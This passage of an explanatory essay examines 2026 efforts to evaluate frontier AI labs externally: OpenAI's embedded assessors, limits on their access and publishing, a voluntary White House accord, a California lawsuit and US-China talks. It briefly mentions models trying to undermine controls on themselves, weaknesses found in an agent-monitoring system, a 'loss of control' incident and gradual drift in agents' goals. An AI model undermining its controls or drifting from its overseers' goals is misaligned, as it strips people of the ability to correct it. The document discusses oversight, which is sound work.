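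OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour.

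METR's assessment comes closest to measuring drift, because METR can sample versions of the model saved at different points in the run. But it covers one run at one company, whereas a treaty would require tracking whole populations of agents that influence one another over many years. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted there were no good approaches for understanding the goals of AI agents when many work together.

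In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's programme but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The programme also falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read staff messages on Slack. Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

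Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage insiders from giving evaluators the help they need.

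At least some evaluators now have more control over what they publish. In June, METR (2026) noted that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Apollo can now publish what it was unable to check. It cannot report what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

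The companies also share evaluators. In October, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and, two days later, the results of an exercise to find weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. A shared evaluator makes companies easier to compare, but anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

The White House accord of 29 September mostly does not address these problems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor could check that a company has working safety controls without learning what its agents value. If companies choose their auditors, they have the same power over them that the plants in Gujarat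 had over theirs. All six companies are American, so the accord gives no rival country a role in enforcement.

A court is more independent of the companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI cannot choose the judge or end the case by withdrawing its consent. But the case relies on specific incidents, and gradual drift may not produce any until it is far advanced.

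The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but neither can inspect the other's agents. Their planned incident channel will be useful mainly for sudden events, such as an agent breaking into a foreign network. Their auditors could also play a blind auditing game against each other using a freely downloadable model, which could teach both governments something about detecting drift without sharing secrets.
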